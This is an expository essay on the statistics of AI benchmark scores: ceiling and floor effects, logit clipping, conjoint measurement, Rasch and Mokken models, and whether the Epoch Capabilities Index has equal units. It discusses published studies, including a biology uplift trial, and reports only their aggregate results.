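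Such errors are common. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports a manual check of 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. It estimates that 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors. Among the virology questions checked, 57% had errors. If a perfect model lost a mark on every flawed question, the test's ceiling would be 93.5%. The real ceiling is probably a little higher, because some faults, such as unclear wording, still leave the marked answer as the best choice.

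Measuring gaps between scores near the ceiling requires a precise estimate of the ceiling. The gap between 90% and 94% is 0.89 logits with a ceiling of 97%, 1.65 with a ceiling of 95% and 2.24 with a ceiling of 94.5%. Models can even score above the supposed ceiling because they memorised the faulty answer key during training or make the same mistakes as the people who wrote it. The safest remedy is to repair or remove the bad questions and mark the test again.

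Floors and ceilings affect some gap formulas more than others. Correcting for a chance score of c divides every failure rate by 1 − c, and this factor cancels in the log error ratio. Lowering the ceiling to u divides every success rate by u, and this factor cancels in the log score ratio. Both adjustments multiply all absolute gaps on a test by the same factor, so they don't change which of two gaps is larger. Neither adjustment cancels in the logit gap, so an error in either limit distorts it.

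### Scores of exactly 0% and 100%

Logits stretch the ends of the scale, so they seem well suited to correcting ceiling effects. But analysts first have to move perfect scores slightly inwards, a step known as clipping, and on a short test the size of that move can determine the result.

When a published table gives one model 100% and another 97% on a 30-question test, their scores differ by one question.

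| Clipping rule | 100% becomes | Gap to 97%, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Half a question short of full marks | 98.3% (59/60) | 0.6 |
| Nothing above 99.5% | 99.5% | 1.8 |
| 0.1 points below full marks | 99.9% | 3.4 |

Using the exact score of 29/30 instead of the rounded 97% adds 0.1 to each gap. Under the last rule, one question counts for more than the distance from 50% to 96%.

Two economics papers from late 2026 use the lower two rules. Zhu measures how fast the price of AI falls when quality stays the same. This requires a capability number for each model, which Zhu derives from 4,605 scores on many benchmarks. Zhu changes only scores of exactly 0 or 1, to 0.001 and 0.999. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measure how fast models lose their share of revenue to newer ones. They clip all accuracies at 0.5% and 99.5% before taking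 logits.

The rule of Zhang and colleagues ties all scores above 99.5%. Zhu's rule keeps scores below 100% distinct but lowers 100% to 99.9%, which can put models in the wrong order on a very long test. A model that gets 1,999 of 2,000 questions right scores 99.95%, a logit of 7.6, and so ranks above a model that gets all 2,000 right, whose logit is 6.9.

Neither rule accounts for test length, although full marks on 2,000 questions are much better evidence of ability than full marks on 30. Lowering a perfect score by half a question does account for length, and it matches Zhu's constant on a test of 500 questions and the limit of Zhang and colleagues on a test of 100.

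For an average over many benchmarks, the choice of constant may make little difference. When Zhu halved the constant, the estimated annual fall in log prices went from 0.50 to 0.49. This is reassuring about the price index, but it isn't evidence about a comparison of two models on one short test. The effect also isn't guaranteed to be small in general. Zhu's statistical model assumes the same random error for every benchmark, about 0.45 logits, and halving the constant moves a perfect score by more than that, 0.69 logits. Zhang and colleagues estimate the error separately for each benchmark, so a benchmark that no longer separates the best models gets less weight.

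### Noise in logits

Stretching the ends of the scale also stretches the random error there. Multiplying the standard error of a score on n questions, √(p(1 − p)/n), by the slope of the logit, 1/(p(1 − p)), gives the approximate standard error of the logit:

1/√(np(1 − p))

With 100 questions, the standard error of a model's log-odds of a correct answer is 0.20 at a score of 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 1.0 at 99%. A tester would need about 2,500 questions to reduce the error at 99% to 0.20.

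The formula is close to 1/√(number of wrong answers) near the ceiling and 1/√(number of right answers) near the floor. A model that gets 99 of 100 questions right has made only one mistake, which gives little information about its error rate.

The approximation breaks down at that point. A model whose true success rate is 99% gets full marks on 100 questions 37% of the time, and the logit of that score is infinite. On a test of 30 questions, a model with a true rate of 90.5% gets full marks one time in 20. So the models at 100% and 97% in the clipping example could easily be equally good, whether clipping puts their gap at 0.6 logits or 3.4.

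Testing a model on more benchmarks can make up for the precision lost to saturation. Zhu found that capability estimates were most precise for the best models, despite having expected saturation to make them least precise. The median standard error was 0.084 for the most capable fifth of models and 0.187 for the least capable fifth, mainly because testers run the best models on more benchmarks.

### What statistical tests conclude near a limit

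When a gap is measured in logits, an analyst can at least see from the large random error near the ceiling that the data reveal little about its size. This is harder to see in percentages, because the random error shrinks near the ceiling along with the gap. Suppose a follower scores 99% on 1,000 questions and the leader is 1 logit ahead, at 99.63%. The lead is 0.6 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 points. An analyst could report with confidence that the models are within 1.4 points of each other, and many readers would take this to mean that they are equally good. Yet the leader's odds of success are 2.7 times the follower's, the same ratio as when a 1-logit lead equals 24.5 points.

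Šimkovic and Träuble investigated this problem after a dispute in psychology. In a 2008 experiment, people who had seen words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly than people who had not. A replication found no difference. The original researcher replied that so many participants had given the harshest rating that no difference could have appeared. Other researchers analysed the data in half a dozen ways and disagreed about whether this was right.

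Šimkovic and Träuble simulated two groups of 50 values with a fixed true difference and moved both groups towards the floor. They repeated each simulation 10,000 times, for six kinds of distribution. In most cases, the chance that standard methods would detect the difference fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero. The estimated difference in raw scores usually shrank towards zero too. For three of the distributions, its confidence interval also narrowed, which made the estimate look more precise even as its error grew. Procedures designed to show that two groups are equivalent then tended to indicate that they were.

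Taking logits of continuous scores between two limits kept the estimated difference near its true value and widened the interval, which is the best possible result when the data contain less information. It didn't help with scores that take only a few values, such as ratings from 0 to 7, where the estimated difference still shrank. A model built for ordered categories recovered the true difference from such data, but this is a best case because the same model had generated the data. When Šimkovic and Träuble fitted it to the disputed experiments, they found that the ceiling was very unlikely to have hidden an effect as large as the original one.

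Their results on *interactions*, where the effect of one factor depends on another, matter most for claims about AI progress. Whether a gap between two developers has narrowed since last year is a question about the interaction between developer and year. All the methods Šimkovic and Träuble tried had trouble when a difference changed in size but not in direction, as when the leader stays ahead by a smaller margin. The standard test on raw scores also sometimes detected an interaction where the simulation contained none.

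### A trial near the floor

A randomised trial in a biology laboratory shows how much a floor can hide. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks, with harmless materials and no human guidance. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025.

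The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The difference was far from statistically significant.

When Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial, they expected much higher completion rates, 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI. That is a gap of 21.6 points, or 1.07 logits. The same 1.07-logit increase from a starting rate of 6.6% would have raised the completion rate to about 17%, a gap of only 10.5 points. The floor would therefore have cut the gap in points by about half, even if AI had helped as much in logits as they expected.

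The trial could easily have missed smaller effects. Hong and colleagues calculated that they would have had a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if AI had doubled the odds of success (0.69 logits), and a 73% chance if it had tripled them, both below the 90% they had aimed for.

The scale also affects which effects the trial can rule out. In percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from −9.9 to +6.9, which excludes the planned gain of 21.6 points. As a ratio of completion rates, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the planned ratio of 2.15 (40.4/18.8). The data therefore rule out that AI added 20 successes per 100 beginners, but not that it more than doubled their success rate. The first result may matter most to someone estimating how many extra people could finish the work, but the second is a concern for anyone who expects the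 starting rate to rise as the methods get easier or the beginners get better.

Counting smaller achievements can help avoid a floor effect. More people succeeded at the individual tasks, and the AI group mostly did better on them. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

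Hong and colleagues had set an easier milestone for each task in advance. For the four tasks after the introductory pipetting exercise, the results were:

| Milestone | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% |
| DNA assembly | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| RNA measurement | 9.2% | 18.2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant by itself. Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks into 22 steps. For every step except the final one in the DNA assembly, the share of people who reached it was larger in the AI group. Depending on the task, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people get further. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

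The 21 steps are weaker evidence than they seem. Nobody can reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, so a group that starts more tasks will tend to be ahead at several later steps too. Many of the steps are also far from making a virus. One is asking for materials, whether or not they are the right ones. The AI group asked for materials sooner, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate as the internet group, because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Using easier outcomes moves the results away from the floor and makes a difference easier to see, but it may no longer be the difference that the trial set out to measure.

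## Could any test show that a scale has equal units?

Anyone with a few rods, each one unit long, can check that a ruler has equal units. Two rods laid end to end should reach the 2 mark, three should reach the 3 mark, and so on. The physicist Norman Campbell, who sat on the British Association's committee on sensation, held that all fundamental measurement depends on combining objects in a similar way. He concluded that psychologists couldn't measure sensations because they can't lay them end to end. According to Luce and Suppes's *Representational Measurement Theory*, Stevens replied that any consistent rule for assigning numbers counts as measurement. His definition lets psychologists call their work measurement, but it gives us no way to check whether the units are equal.

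### Equal units without adding

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a check, called *conjoint measurement*, that doesn't require combining anything. It applies when two factors affect an outcome, as a model's ability and a question's easiness both affect the chance of a right answer. The check uses only the order of the outcomes. If that order meets certain conditions, we can give every model and every question a number so that a higher sum of the two always means a better chance of a right answer. Luce and Tukey proved that these numbers form interval scales with a common unit, because any nonlinear rescaling would stop the sums from matching the order of the outcomes.

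*Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) explains, for exam candidates, how trade-offs between ability and question difficulty define a unit. Suppose model B does exactly as well on a hard question as model A does on an easier one. B's lead over A then exactly offsets the difference in difficulty between the two questions. If model C does as well on the hard question as B does on the easier one, C's lead over B offsets the same difference, so the two leads are equal. The same pair of questions can be used to compare leads along the whole row of models, and every other pair must give the same result about which leads are equal.

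One of the conditions is *independence*. A model that beats another on one question must beat it on every question, and a question that is harder than another for one model must be harder for all of them. Independence isn't enough to establish equal units, as some invented scores show.

| | Hard test | Medium test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 32% | 55% |
| Middling model | 30% | 50% | 72% |
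| Strong model | 60% | 70% | 90% |

Independence holds here, because the scores rise along every row and down every column. The weak model does better on the medium test (32%) than the middling model does on the hard test (30%), so switching from the hard test to the medium one has a larger effect than switching from the weak model to the middling one. The middling model also does better on the easy test (72%) than the strong model does on the medium test (70%), so switching from the medium test to the easy one has a larger effect than switching from the middling model to the strong one. Together, these imply that the weak model should do better on the easy test than the strong model does on the hard test, but it does worse (55% against 60%).

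Write a, b and c for the abilities of the three models, from weak to strong, and x, y and z for the easiness of the tests, from hard to easy. The condition is then:

if a + y > b + x and b + z > c + y, then a + z > c + x

Adding the first two inequalities and cancelling b and y gives the third, hence the name *double cancellation*. No numbers for these models and tests can satisfy all the comparisons in the table. Converting the scores to logits or applying any other monotone transformation wouldn't help, because the argument uses only the order of the scores. If the weak model had scored 62% on the easy test, the table would satisfy double cancellation.

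Larger tables must meet further cancellation conditions. The theorem also assumes that no gap is infinitely large compared with another, and that there are enough models and questions to find exact matches. No finite set of results can check those assumptions directly.

### The Rasch model

Item response theory is a family of models from educational testing that estimate ability and difficulty together. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest in 1960:

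P = σ(θ − δ)

The chance P that someone of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty δ is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic curve. This is the Elo formula in different units, with the question as the opponent. Taking logits of both sides gives ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − δ, so one more unit of ability adds one logit on every question. For example, it could raise the chance from 12% to 27% on a hard question and from 73% to 88% on an easy one.

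The usual argument that the Rasch model has equal units is that a lead of one unit has the same effect on the odds at every point of the scale, whichever question we ask. We can also compare two people who answered different questions, a feature Rasch called "specific objectivity". Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, describe the model as conjoint measurement with an allowance for chance. If the model is true, the order of the probabilities depends only on ability plus easiness, so the cancellation conditions hold.

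Conjoint measurement doesn't require a logistic curve, however. As Perline and colleagues point out, ability and easiness also add if a normal curve turns their sum into a probability. The two curves give slightly different probabilities, so enough data could in principle distinguish them, provided that ability and easiness do add.

### Stretching the scale

Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, raised a more basic problem. Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, analysed six sets of test data and found that the chance of success tended to rise more steeply with ability on harder questions. He could remove this inconvenient correlation by stretching the ability scale. The stretch didn't affect how well the model fitted, because it left every prediction the same. For the Rasch model, let g be any increasing function and let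 θ* = g(θ). Then

P = σ(θ − δ)

P = σ(g⁻¹(θ*) − δ)

Each person has a new ability and each question has a new curve, but all the probabilities are the same. So both versions will fit the answers equally well, however many we collect.

According to Ballou, the stretch that Lord used the following year is roughly 1.17θ + 0.23θ² + 0.03θ³, apart from a constant. On the new scale, which Lord called ω, the step from θ = 1 to θ = 2 is about three times as long as the step from θ = −2 to θ = −1. Lord (1975) saw "no firm basis for preferring the θ scale to the ω scale".

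Ballou replies that the answers contain more information than a ranking. On the θ scale, if a question is swapped for a harder one, the same increase in ability makes up for the swap at every level of ability. Stretching the scale unevenly destroys this relation, so we have a reason to prefer θ to ω if the Rasch model is true.

The reply works less well against the exponential stretch. Put A = e^θ for ability and D = e^δ for difficulty, and the Rasch model becomes

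P = A/(A + D)

On the scale A = e^θ, equal *ratios* of ability make up for the same swap of questions, and a rule about ratios is as natural as one about differences. Luce and Suppes note that every additive representation has a multiplicative version like this. Yearly models at θ = 0, 1 and 2 are evenly spaced, but their A values are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the gaps grow. No test result could show that one description is right and the other wrong.

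Ballou illustrates the choice with a factory where 30 workers rotate among 30 machines. At first, the firm knows only the daily output of each pairing. A measurement theorist finds that the outputs meet the conditions of conjoint measurement and gives each worker a productivity number. An engineer then uses a stopwatch and finds that output depends on the product of two quantities, the share of the day the worker spends working and the share of the day the machine runs. The engineer proposes the worker's share as the measure of productivity, and the theorist's number is the logarithm of that share.

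For the engineer, going from 25% of the day to 50% is the same improvement as going from 50% to 75%. On the theorist's scale, the two improvements are 0.69 and 0.41. Both scales have equal units, and Ballou concludes that the firm has to decide which one measures what it cares about.

### Different slopes, or no curve at all

Real questions differ in how sharply they separate strong candidates from weak ones. The *two-parameter model*, familiar from Epoch AI's index, gives each question a slope α as well as a difficulty:

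P = σ(α(θ − δ))

Suppose two questions both have difficulty 0, but one has a slope of 1 and the other a slope of 2. A model at θ = −1 has a 27% chance of answering the shallower question correctly and a 12% chance on the steeper one. A model at θ = 1 has a 73% chance on the shallower question and an 88% chance on the steeper one. The steeper question is harder for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one, so independence fails. The same two-unit increase in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.4 on the shallower question and by 55 on the steeper one.

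Ballou thinks some supporters of the Rasch model go too far in concluding that it alone can give an interval scale. An extension of Luce and Tukey's theorem allows a third factor that multiplies the sum of the other two, as the slope does here. If the extended conditions hold, ability is still on an interval scale, though a one-unit difference in ability no longer has the same effect on every question. Multiple-choice results that seem to meet the simple conditions will stop doing so once an analyst allows for guessing, unless all the questions are equally easy to guess.

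The Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken assumed much less. In the model he published in 1971, the chance of a right answer never falls as ability rises, and in a stricter version the curves of different questions never cross. The curves can otherwise have any shape. Many more tests fit such a model, and the number of right answers still puts people in order. But however the ability scale is stretched, the result is another Mokken model that fits equally well, so the model has no units. The stricter version guarantees independence but not double cancellation. The Rasch model has units because it also assumes that every curve is the same curve shifted left or right.

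### Tests on real data

Perline and colleagues looked for double cancellation in two sets of answers. The first came from 1,094 Danish military recruits who took an intelligence test, data that Rasch had presented as a good fit. The second covered 490 released prisoners and nine yes-or-no items, such as whether the person had finished school, which the US parole board used to predict how parole would go. The researchers grouped people by total score, calculated the share of each group that passed each item, and checked every table of three groups by three items.

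Double cancellation was violated in 11% of the testable tables for the recruits and 24% for the prisoners, counting only the version of the check that independence doesn't nearly guarantee. An earlier study had found rates between 0.2% and 2.6%. The standard measure of overall fit to the Rasch model did not reveal the violations in the parole data, where the fit looked slightly too good. So a good fit by the usual statistics isn't evidence of equal units.

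Even so, the failure had little effect on the estimates. Perline and colleagues also ran a program that searched for the monotone transformation that made the parole data most nearly additive. Its ability estimates correlated at 0.997 with those from the Rasch model.

The violation rates are hard to interpret because some groups had only 10 or 15 people, and chance will often reverse the order of two percentages. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* (2025) traces the later work. George Karabatsos introduced a method in 2001 that allows for such noise. Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved the method and applied it to a reading assessment that its makers had designed to have equal units. Domingue's 2012 dissertation of the same title reports that an existing test scale seemed to satisfy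 the conditions under Karabatsos's method but failed under the improved one. In the dissertation's simulations of how schools and governments use test scores, though, the resulting distortions did little harm.

These checks need a lot of data. In simulations from *Applying Bayesian checks*, the method often missed violations with 250 test-takers but worked consistently with 1,000. Double cancellation is only the simplest of the cancellation conditions, and Karabatsos (2017) has since developed a test of the whole set. A pass is also weaker evidence than it sounds because, as Ballou points out, test makers who use the Rasch model throw away questions that don't fit it.

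AI evaluators have far fewer test-takers. Lewis counts about 200 models in Epoch AI's index, most of them tested on only a minority of its benchmarks. But evaluators can easily restart a language model before each attempt at a question, so that one attempt doesn't affect the next. Perline and colleagues remark that we could estimate each probability directly if a person could answer the same question many times in this way, which is impossible. A few dozen models and questions, with a thousand attempts at each pairing, would give tables with very little noise.

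### Is ability a quantity at all?

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued for decades that psychometricians assume what they ought to test. They can usually rank people by an ability such as mathematics. They then treat the ability as a quantity and assume that a suitable model will reveal the distances between people. But some things have an order without having amounts. One proof can be more elegant than another, and it doesn't follow that we could say by how many units. Michell calls the step from order to quantity "the psychometrician's fallacy". *Measurement Theory*, a textbook chapter on the debate, reports the view that taking this criticism seriously would require major changes in psychology. Luce and Suppes leave ability testing out of their survey because psychometricians have provided no axioms for it.

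Michell also noticed that in the Rasch model, the distances between abilities come entirely from randomness in the answers. If test-takers never slipped and never got lucky, each would correctly answer every question up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it, and the results would show only an order. Oddly, this means we would learn less about the distances from a more precise test. This could be a practical problem for repeated testing of AI models if a model's success rate on a given question is usually close to 0% or 100%.

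A defender can answer that randomness is often informative. If one chess player beats another 55% of the time, the two are closer in strength than a pair in which one player always wins. That is fair, but it assumes luck plays an equal part throughout the scale. If easy questions involve more careless slips than hard ones do, a one-logit gap doesn't represent the same difference in ability at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

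Michell charges that psychologists don't test whether the attributes they measure are quantitative, and the work of Karabatsos and Domingue partly answers him. An experiment would give stronger evidence than any analysis of existing answers. In reading research, for example, an experimenter could make a text harder by an amount that should exactly cancel a pupil's progress, then check whether the pupil's score stays the same.

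Other critics reject the choice between order and equal units. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) argues that the distinction is too coarse and should be defined by what researchers believe about a scale. Strictly, an ordinal scale allows any stretching that preserves order, even if it makes one point worth more than all the others combined. Hardly anyone who uses a mathematics test believes that one of its points could be worth that much. A researcher who is sure that no point is worth more than twice any other can conclude that a 30-point gap is larger than a 10-point gap anywhere on the scale, but not that it is larger than a 20-point gap. *Against Prohibition (Or, When Using Ordinal Scales to Compare Groups Is OK)* (Larroulet Philippi, 2022) opposes a general ban on comparing group averages on ordinal scales.

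### From answering questions to what people care about

Lewis argues that even if a benchmark passed all of these tests, its units wouldn't be units of capability, because the Rasch model covers only the first of the two steps he distinguishes, from scores to a trait. That trait is only a tendency to answer questions of this kind correctly. The second step is from that tendency to mathematical ability in any wider sense, and nothing in the model makes the two proportional. Lewis compares this to football, where a stopwatch measures running speed in good units and faster players are better, other things being equal, but nobody thinks skill is proportional to speed.

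Lewis describes this as a choice between two bad options. An evaluator can select questions until they fit the Rasch model, which gives equal units but measures the wrong thing, or accept all the relevant questions and use a model like Mokken's, which measures roughly the right thing but has no units. Most measurement models in use fall between the two and have some of both problems.

Ballou finds one consequence of the Rasch model odd, and it supports Lewis. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 90% takes the same increase in ability whether the question is trivial or extremely hard. A teacher who thinks about how long each improvement takes, or what a pupil can do afterwards, may find that hard to believe. This shows that equal amounts of Rasch ability needn't be equal amounts of learning, but it doesn't show that the Rasch units are unequal.

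Lewis also compares AI capability with temperature. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in quite the same way, so early thermometers disagreed about which intervals were equal. Physicists resolved the disagreement by improving their theories and instruments together. Lewis says AI researchers might do the same, but he thinks their prospects are worse. Measures of AI progress differ in their whole shape, not just by small distortions as the thermometers did. AI also has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water, and benchmark writers choose new questions to suit the current models.

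Those differences are real, but the history of temperature also weakens his argument. Physicists never completed the second step, if that means showing that degrees are proportional to hotness as people ordinarily understand it. Instead, they found a quantity that made many laws simple, and came to care about that. A scale of AI capability could be accepted in the same way, for example if it gave a simple law relating the computing power used in training to success at many kinds of work. It wouldn't have to match anyone's prior sense of how much better one model is than another.

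Even a good theory may leave a choice of scale. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a temperature scale on which heat passing down one degree in an ideal engine always yields the same work. He then replaced it with the absolute scale that physicists use today, and his original scale is in effect the logarithm of the new one. A rise from 100 to 200 kelvins equals a rise from 200 to 300 on today's scale, but is 1.7 times as large on the original. Thomson's two scales differ in the same way that the engineer and the theorist disagree in Ballou's factory.

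Someone who thinks units need only serve a purpose can avoid much of the difficulty. If a firm has 1,000 equally valuable jobs and the test consists of such jobs, no second step is needed. Lewis would accept this. He recommends arguing about specific questions in their own units, and regards economic measures as the least bad summary of AI progress. But he thinks some definitions are worse than others, and that defining musicianship as the speed of playing notes would be a bad one.

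That seems right, and it is compatible with choosing units for a purpose. The firm's count of completed jobs is a bad measure of how much the model has improved at programming, because equal increases in the count may correspond to very unequal increases in the difficulty of the work the model can do.

Lewis adds that people can sometimes compare gaps without units. For example, the United States is less democratic than Iceland and more democratic than North Korea, but much closer to Iceland.

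## Do indices that combine many benchmarks give equal units?

An index that combines many benchmarks can order models over a much wider range than any single test, but its units are equal only if the curve it assumes between capability and score has the right shape. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. That paper applies the two-parameter model to whole benchmarks, as if each were a single question. An AI model with capability C has an expected score of σ(α(C − D)) on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α. Statisticians call the curve σ the *link function*, and here it is logistic.

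### Fitting the scale

The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer because those models do little to link the benchmarks together. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The researchers fixed two of these values by choice and estimated the other 253 from the scores.

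A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It calculates the scores these values imply and adds up the squared differences between them and the real scores. It then adds a small penalty on large values, known as regularisation, which stops the estimates from drifting to extremes where data are scarce. The program adjusts the values repeatedly until it can't make this total any smaller.

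The scores don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. If every capability and difficulty went up by 5, each C − D, and therefore every implied score, would stay the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes would also leave the implied scores unchanged. The researchers therefore gave WinoGrande, a set of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This puts GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. Choosing the zero and unit this way doesn't prevent the scale from being an interval scale, since Celsius also has an arbitrary zero and unit. Using a different benchmark as the reference changed the results very little.

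### Getting past a ceiling

Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1. A middling model scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. Its capability is therefore 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2 units below the hard test's, so the hard test is 4 units more difficult. Now suppose a weak model scores 50% on the easy test and a strong model scores 50% on the hard one. A score of 50% means that capability equals difficulty, so the strong model is 4 units ahead of the weak one.

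Neither test alone could have measured that lead well. The strong model would score about 98% on the easy test and the weak model about 2% on the hard one, and at those scores a few more right or wrong answers change the logit a lot. Longer chains of overlapping tests can connect models that have no test in common, which is why the index has no maximum.

The total distance along the chain depends on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the middling model's score of 12% would put it only 1 unit below the test's difficulty, and the strong model's lead would be 3 units. Estimating a slope requires several models with scores spread over the middle of the range.

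The size of the lead also depends on the curve. In the original example, which uses a logistic curve, the strong model's lead is 4 times the distance between scores of 50% and 73% on one of the tests. It is 3.8 times that distance with a normal curve, and 3.3 times if scores rise in a straight line.

The scale is least reliable at the top, where nearly all models score close to zero on the newest tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its difficulty estimates for these tests are probably too high. The logistic curve approaches 0% but never reaches it, so if every model scores exactly 0%, the fit keeps improving as the estimated difficulty rises, and only the penalty on large values limits the estimate. Scores slightly above zero don't help much. A model that scores 2% could be 4 units below the test's difficulty if the test's slope is 1, or 1 unit below if the slope is 4. Until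 some models do well on a test, the data can't show how far out of reach it is.

### Trying another curve

The researchers chose an S-shaped logistic curve because they supposed that scores rise roughly in proportion to capability until a benchmark becomes too easy or too hard, and the curve is a smooth version of that pattern. As a check, they also fitted a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The R² was 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the clipped line, and the typical error was about ten percentage points for both.

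The two curves fit equally well, but they imply different gaps. If a model goes from 50% to 73% on a benchmark and then to 96%, the two gains are equal on the clipped line, but the second is 2.2 times the first on the logistic curve.

The disagreement is smaller for most models in the index. A model's estimated capability depends on several benchmarks, and the logistic curve is nearly straight between 20% and 80%, so a model with most of its scores in that range will get a similar estimate from either curve. In principle, more data could show which curve fits better. Chess organisations faced the same choice, and Lewis recounts in a footnote that they replaced a normal curve with a logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. But he points out that the curves differ mainly near their ends, where benchmark scores are noisy.

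Another possible check is to compare the scale with a different measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a *time horizon* for each model, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. The researchers fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on 60% of the models that had both measures, then tested it on the rest, where the R² was 0.85. The median R² for single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, so the combined scale predicts time horizons better than most of those benchmarks do.

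This is good evidence that the scale captures something general, but weaker evidence that its units are equal. The straight line appears only after taking the logarithm of the time horizon. On this fit, a gain of 0.19 units doubles the horizon, whether from one hour to two or from 20 hours to 40. Someone who thinks hours are the right units would call the second gain 20 times as large. As Lewis notes, METR estimates its time horizons with a similar logistic model, so the two measures share the assumption that needs checking.

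### What ten points of ECI mean

Epoch AI maintains an updated version of the scale, the ECI, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet now scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between them. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 nano has an ECI of about 139 and scored 8% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, while GPT-5 mini has an ECI of about 142 and scored 19%. All ECI values can shift slightly when new results come in, even for models that nobody has retested.

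Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index now uses Bayesian statistics. The fit produces a range of plausible values for each model's capability instead of one best value, and Epoch AI reports the average with a 90% interval. To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes models that have taken only tests far too easy or too hard for them. The interval shows how uncertain a model's position is relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no uncertainty because Epoch AI fixed their values. It accounts for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that the logistic curve is the wrong shape.

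Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. When the index launched, for example, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

The equation gives this claim a definite meaning. On any one benchmark, ten more points of ECI always multiply the odds of success by the same factor. That factor is about 2.2 for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and about 8 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with the same difficulty and a steeper slope. The expected scores are:

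| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6% | 0.01% |
| 110 | 5.6% | 0.06% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

An ECI increase from 100 to 110 adds 3 percentage points on WeirdML, and an increase from 140 to 150 adds 20. The logistic curve makes these two gains equal in ECI, but the scores don't show that they are equally impressive.

People's impressions don't clearly support the intervals either. When the Rosetta Stone paper included older models, it estimated the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at 1.0, yet many people found the earlier step more striking. The paper suggests that people had got used to strong models because several were released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that the estimates for early models rest on few scores. The first explanation seems plausible, but it would make impressions a poor check on the scale, whether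 or not they agree with it.

### Lewis's objections

Lewis compares ECI with IQ. Makers of traditional IQ tests rank people by their scores and then spread the ranks over a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition. ECI's units likewise depend on the choice of a logistic curve, which is the indeterminacy that Lord described.

Lewis regards the choice of curve as a fairly small problem by itself. He thinks another reasonable curve would move some models closer together and others further apart without changing the overall picture. To show this, he replaced each model's ECI with its rank, which discards all information about distances, and found that the ranks and the ECI scores correlated at about 0.97.

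That correlation is weak evidence of equal units, because correlations are insensitive to spacing. The numbers from 1 to 10 also correlate at 0.97 with their squares, although the gaps between the squares grow from 3 to 19. Lewis himself says that rank would be a terrible measure of progress. A company that released one large advance as a hundred small updates would raise the top rank by a hundred.

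He puts more weight on the assumption that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark. The fit can shift the curve sideways and stretch it, but on each of the 41 benchmarks, a rise from 50% to 73% must represent the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95%. A benchmark that mixes many easy questions with a few extremely hard ones wouldn't fit this curve, because scores would rise quickly and then stay almost level for a long time. Allowing each benchmark its own curve produces a model like Mokken's, which has an order but no units.

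The shape matters because people design benchmarks to separate current models. Suppose progress slows down, but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last. Models could still go from 10% to 90% as quickly as before, so a chart of raw scores would show no slowdown. The index can show it, since the newer benchmarks should have steeper slopes, but only by assuming that all the benchmarks share a common shape.

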